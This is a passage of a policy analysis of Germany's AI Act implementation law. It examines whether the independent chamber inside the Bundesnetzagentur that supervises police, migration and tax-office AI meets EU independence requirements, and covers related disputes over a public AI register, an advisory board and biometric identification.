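The agency still has some time, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. But the bans already apply, and companies need advice well before the new duties begin. The 30-day rule makes a well-staffed authority answer quickly, but with a staff shortage it could let tests on real people begin before anyone has read the plan. The authority can still stop a test later.

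The Länder face the same problem with less help. The AfD complained in committee that the federal government refused to compensate the Länder for the extra work, citing the constitutional rule that each level of government pays for its own tasks. Proper checks of the cancer software in Schätzl's example will therefore depend largely on posts that the 16 Land parliaments have to fund.

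## Who should supervise the state's own use of AI

Discrimination and opacity, two of the risks Schätzl named in March, matter even more when the state itself uses AI. A customer who distrusts a bank's scoring system can try another bank, but nobody can choose a different police force or asylum office. The AI Act sets stricter conditions for the supervisors of some state uses, and critics doubt that Germany has met them.

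### What Article 74(8) requires

Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, the justice system and democratic processes such as elections. It includes biometric systems, such as face recognition, that authorities use in these fields. To supervise these systems, member states must choose "either the competent data protection supervisory authorities" or "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions". These conditions are in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors. Supervision "shall in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities".

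The directive sets a high standard for the supervisory authority. Nobody outside the authority may influence or instruct its members. It must have its own staff, directed only by its members, and a separate public budget. Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints the members. They need suitable qualifications, "in particular in the area of the protection of personal data".

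### The chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur

§ 4 of the Bundesregierung's bill creates an independent chamber (UKIM) inside the Bundesnetzagentur rather than choosing Germany's data protection authorities as supervisors. The agency's president chairs the chamber, and the two vice-presidents are the other members. They decide by simple majority, and the president breaks ties.

The chamber may neither seek nor accept instructions. It has its own office and can use the agency's staff and money, and employees answer only to its members while they work for it. It must also report to the Bundestag every year. The first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. The government modelled the chamber on the ruling chambers in which the agency already decides regulatory cases. It had also considered making the whole agency or a single department independent, but thought a chamber best balanced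 legal requirements and practicality. Parliament left § 4 unchanged, as the Bundestag's committee report shows.

The chamber supervises only part of the state's AI. It covers the federal police and the federal migration office, but each Land names its own authority for its police and courts. If the Federal Employment Agency used AI to decide on benefits, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise it without the chamber's special independence.

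Federal tax offices have even more protection from outside supervision. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a tax office of breaking the AI Act, § 2(7) allows it to act only with the finance ministry's agreement. It can set the ministry a deadline, but if they still disagree when the deadline expires, the ministry takes over the case and supervises its own administration. The government based this arrangement on the constitution's special rules for tax administration. Article 74(8) of the AI Act does not clearly forbid it, because ordinary tax administration does not count as law enforcement under the Act, but the arrangement is a weak safeguard for taxpayers.

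### Whether the chamber meets the conditions

The case against the chamber is that the AI Act requires a supervisor that meets the directive's conditions, and that the chamber does not meet all of them. The government agrees that the Act requires this but disputes that the chamber falls short.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, put the objection more strongly at a Science Media Center press briefing. He said the ministry draft, which already contained the chamber, might breach EU law and that Germany was knowingly risking infringement proceedings. He said many member states leave these fields to their data protection authorities, which makes Germany the exception. He also said the AI Act requires this arrangement, but Article 74(8) clearly allows another body. Whether the chamber is lawful therefore depends on whether it meets the directive's conditions.

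| Condition in the directive | What German law provides | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No outside influence or instructions | § 4 rules out both | The members also run an agency whose AI work the digital ministry oversees |
| Own staff under the members' direction | Staff answer only to the chamber while they work for it | They remain employees of the agency |
| Separate public budget | The chamber can use the agency's money | § 4 gives it no budget of its own |
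| Appointment by parliament, government or head of state | The Federal President appoints the members | None, since the directive allows this |
| Expertise, particularly in data protection | § 4 sets no requirement | Members may lack it |

The overlap of roles is hard to defend. Die Linke told the committee that a chamber with the same leadership as the agency probably does not meet the AI Act's requirements for independence. In 2012, the European Court of Justice ruled against Austria over a similar problem with its data protection commission. The commission's members were formally free from instructions, but the court found that this was not enough, partly because a federal official managed the commission's business and its office belonged to the Federal Chancellery. The German arrangement is less extreme, because the Bundesnetzagentur does not answer to the interior ministry, which runs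 the federal police. But the ministry that oversees its AI work belongs to the same government.

In a statement for the committee's hearing, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, Pia Sombetzki (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making, pointed out that one of the vice-presidents is responsible only for energy, so the chamber's three members may not be equally able to judge a case. German law requires the official who leads the supervision of online platforms, also at the Bundesnetzagentur, to have relevant expertise, but § 4 contains no such rule. The government had already argued that the chamber's high rank suited the importance of the rights at stake, and that the general rules on appointing the agency's leadership satisfied the directive. High rank may help the chamber stand up to a ministry, but it does not give a vice-president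 who specialises in energy the expertise to assess police databases.

Sombetzki's objection to the appointments is weaker. The Bundesnetzagentur's advisory board, which Schätzl joined in 2022, proposes candidates for the three posts, but the government makes the final decision. The federal data protection commissioner is elected by the Bundestag and has a separate budget. This makes the commissioner more independent, but the directive allows governments to appoint supervisors.

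Resources are also a problem. The consumer federation vzbv criticised a cut from 129 to 43 in the posts planned for the agency's AI work (Blinn, 2026, *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*). The chamber depends on the agency for its staff.

### The case for one pool of expertise

The government had three practical reasons for keeping the task at the Bundesnetzagentur. Splitting supervision would leave companies and public bodies unsure whom to contact. Different authorities might interpret the AI Act differently, especially since data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and, in the government's view, have no experience of product regulation. AI specialists are also scarce, and several authorities would have to compete for them.

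Specialists are scarce, but that does not make this chamber necessary, because the Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre could lend its expertise to a data protection authority just as it could to a Land office. Choosing data protection authorities would not have split the chamber's work among many of them either. The chamber deals with federal bodies, for which the federal commissioner alone is responsible, and the Länder have to name their own supervisors in any case. The argument about contacts is stronger for a company that sells similar software to the police and to private customers, since it would otherwise deal with two federal authorities.

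The federal data protection commissioner at the time, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, objected to the government's reasoning but did not call the chamber unlawful. Her *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) called the remark about product regulation a problematic generalisation and pointed out that the AI Act itself uses the independence of data protection authorities as its standard for the most sensitive fields. Other data protection authorities went further and asked to take over supervision themselves, heise online reported.

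Specht-Riemenschneider mainly asked for binding cooperation. Data protection authorities would write guidelines that AI supervisors had to follow, and supervisors would have to consult them in complex cases. She relied on a 2023 judgment about Meta, in which the European Court of Justice required other authorities to coordinate with data protection authorities when applying data protection law. Her proposal would have kept the chamber but given it more expertise. The bill only required AI supervisors to involve data protection authorities in cases that touched on those authorities' work. The Greens copied her proposal for binding guidelines into their motion, which the coalition and the AfD rejected in committee.

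The Bundestag elected her successor, Moritz Hennemann, on 25 June 2026 (Bitkom, 2026), and he began a five-year term around the start of October (Kulbatzki, 2026, *Neuer Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter*). Hennemann promised to be neither especially tough nor especially lax. He praised plans to reform data protection law but criticised the government's plans to expand the intelligence services and weaken freedom of information (Dachwitz, 2026, *„Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen“*). A headline summed up his view that AI also needs stop signs (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Datenschutzbeauftragter*). He will be able to comment formally on the chamber, because the government must involve the data protection authorities when it reviews the supervisory structure.

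### A face on recorded video

Suppose someone attacks a passenger at a railway station. The police compare the attacker's face in recorded video with their stored photographs and match it to the wrong man. The chamber supervises the system if the federal police run the search, but the Land's authority supervises it if the attack happened in the street outside and the Land's police run the same software.

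| Question | Federal police | Land police |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system meet the AI Act's requirements? | Independent chamber | Authority named by the Land |
| Did the police handle the man's data lawfully? | Federal data protection commissioner | The Land's data protection authority |
| Was this particular search lawful? | A court, if he challenges it | A court, if he challenges it |

Once the high-risk duties apply, the chamber can check whether the system is accurate enough and whether the police documented its use. Under § 4(5), it cannot decide whether the police should have searched for this man. Courts can already review individual investigations, and the government wanted to avoid contradictory decisions.

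That is sensible where a judge approves a search beforehand. But the AI Act requires no prior approval when police use such a system to identify a suspect for the first time, based on objective facts directly linked to the offence, as they do in the example. The man may therefore get a court's decision only if he finds out about the search. Until then, the data protection authority is the more useful check, because it can examine on its own initiative how the police handle data.

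He can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur's central complaints office whichever police force used the AI system, and the office also informs any authority that protects fundamental rights in the field concerned. He can complain separately to the data protection authority about the use of his data. Blinn warned that people might then have to deal with different authorities by portal, letter or even fax. Blinn wanted all communication to stay in the central portal, as it does for complaints about online platforms. Parliament made the complaints system easier to use but did not adopt this rule.

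If the chamber finds a violation, it must notify the body that oversees the federal police and let that body comment before the chamber acts. With most public bodies, a supervisor can skip this step in an emergency, but § 9(3) expressly rules that out for law enforcement. The interior ministry cannot veto the chamber's decision, but it always gets advance notice, even when a faulty system is causing harm and the chamber needs to act urgently.

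### The register, the advisory board and biometric identification

A wrongly identified man can complain only if he knows the police used AI. AlgorithmWatch and the Greens therefore wanted a public register of the AI systems that federal authorities use. Sombetzki proposed that each entry should state the system's purpose, its effects on fundamental rights and who is responsible for it. The Netherlands already has such a register. Germany's digital ministry runs an online catalogue, the Marketplace of AI Possibilities, but entries are voluntary.

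The AI Act provides for an EU database of high-risk systems, but entries on law enforcement and migration go into a non-public section. A German register would have had to make more public to help in the example. The man, journalists and members of parliament could then have learned that the federal police used face recognition at all, though the man would not have learned about his own case. Some operational details would have to stay secret, which justifies limiting what an entry contains but not going without a register.

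The proposed advisory board would have brought researchers, civil society and affected people into the Bundesnetzagentur's work, and it would have had a right to information from the authorities. It was modelled on the board that already advises the agency on online platforms. The law requires the coordination centre to involve such groups appropriately and regularly, but Blinn objected that a single hearing each year could meet that requirement.

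The Greens also wanted to ban AI-based biometric identification in public spaces, whether live or on recorded video. The AI Act prohibits most live identification by police, with exceptions such as searching for kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack. It allows searches of recordings under certain conditions and lets member states adopt stricter rules. A motion in the Bundestag noted that the cabinet's bill contained no such restrictions.

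All three demands failed. Instead of an advisory board, the coalition chose the digital committee's half-yearly consultations, arguing that the AI Act is complex and needs continuous, independent and transparent input from experts. These meetings can help members of parliament, but they give outsiders no right to see the agency's documents or question its decisions.

The committee report contains no explicit reason for rejecting the public register or the biometric ban. The CDU/CSU said generally that it wanted to use existing structures rather than create new bureaucracy. The SPD cited the non-public register for critical infrastructure, which does not make policing more transparent to the public.

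### What the SPD and Schätzl have said

The SPD group had been more ambitious before. In February 2024, its rapporteurs for the AI Act, Marvi and Zorn, wrote in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* that the group had campaigned early for far-reaching bans on biometric surveillance. They also noted that member states could add protection against remote biometric identification, and said the group wanted to use such options.

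The implementing act does not use this one. The SPD could argue that limits on police investigations belong in criminal procedure law, not in a law about supervisors, but the government planned to expand police powers in criminal procedure law. SPD justice minister Stefanie Hubig defended a proposal to let police use face recognition on social media, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. Hubig argued that it would speed up searches that police are already allowed to do by hand. The government said the proposal would create neither a permanent database nor live surveillance of public webcams. The plan may therefore avoid what the AI Act forbids, but it is far from the bans the SPD group once supported.

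Schätzl did not sign the 2024 statement. In his March speech he mentioned discrimination and opacity, but not the chamber, the public register, the advisory board or biometric identification. When he said that supervision that works matters more than formal responsibility, he was talking about the whole network of authorities. Supporters of the chamber could cite that remark to argue for pooled expertise, and critics to demand supervisors who know data protection. His own position is not clear from the remark or from his group's votes.
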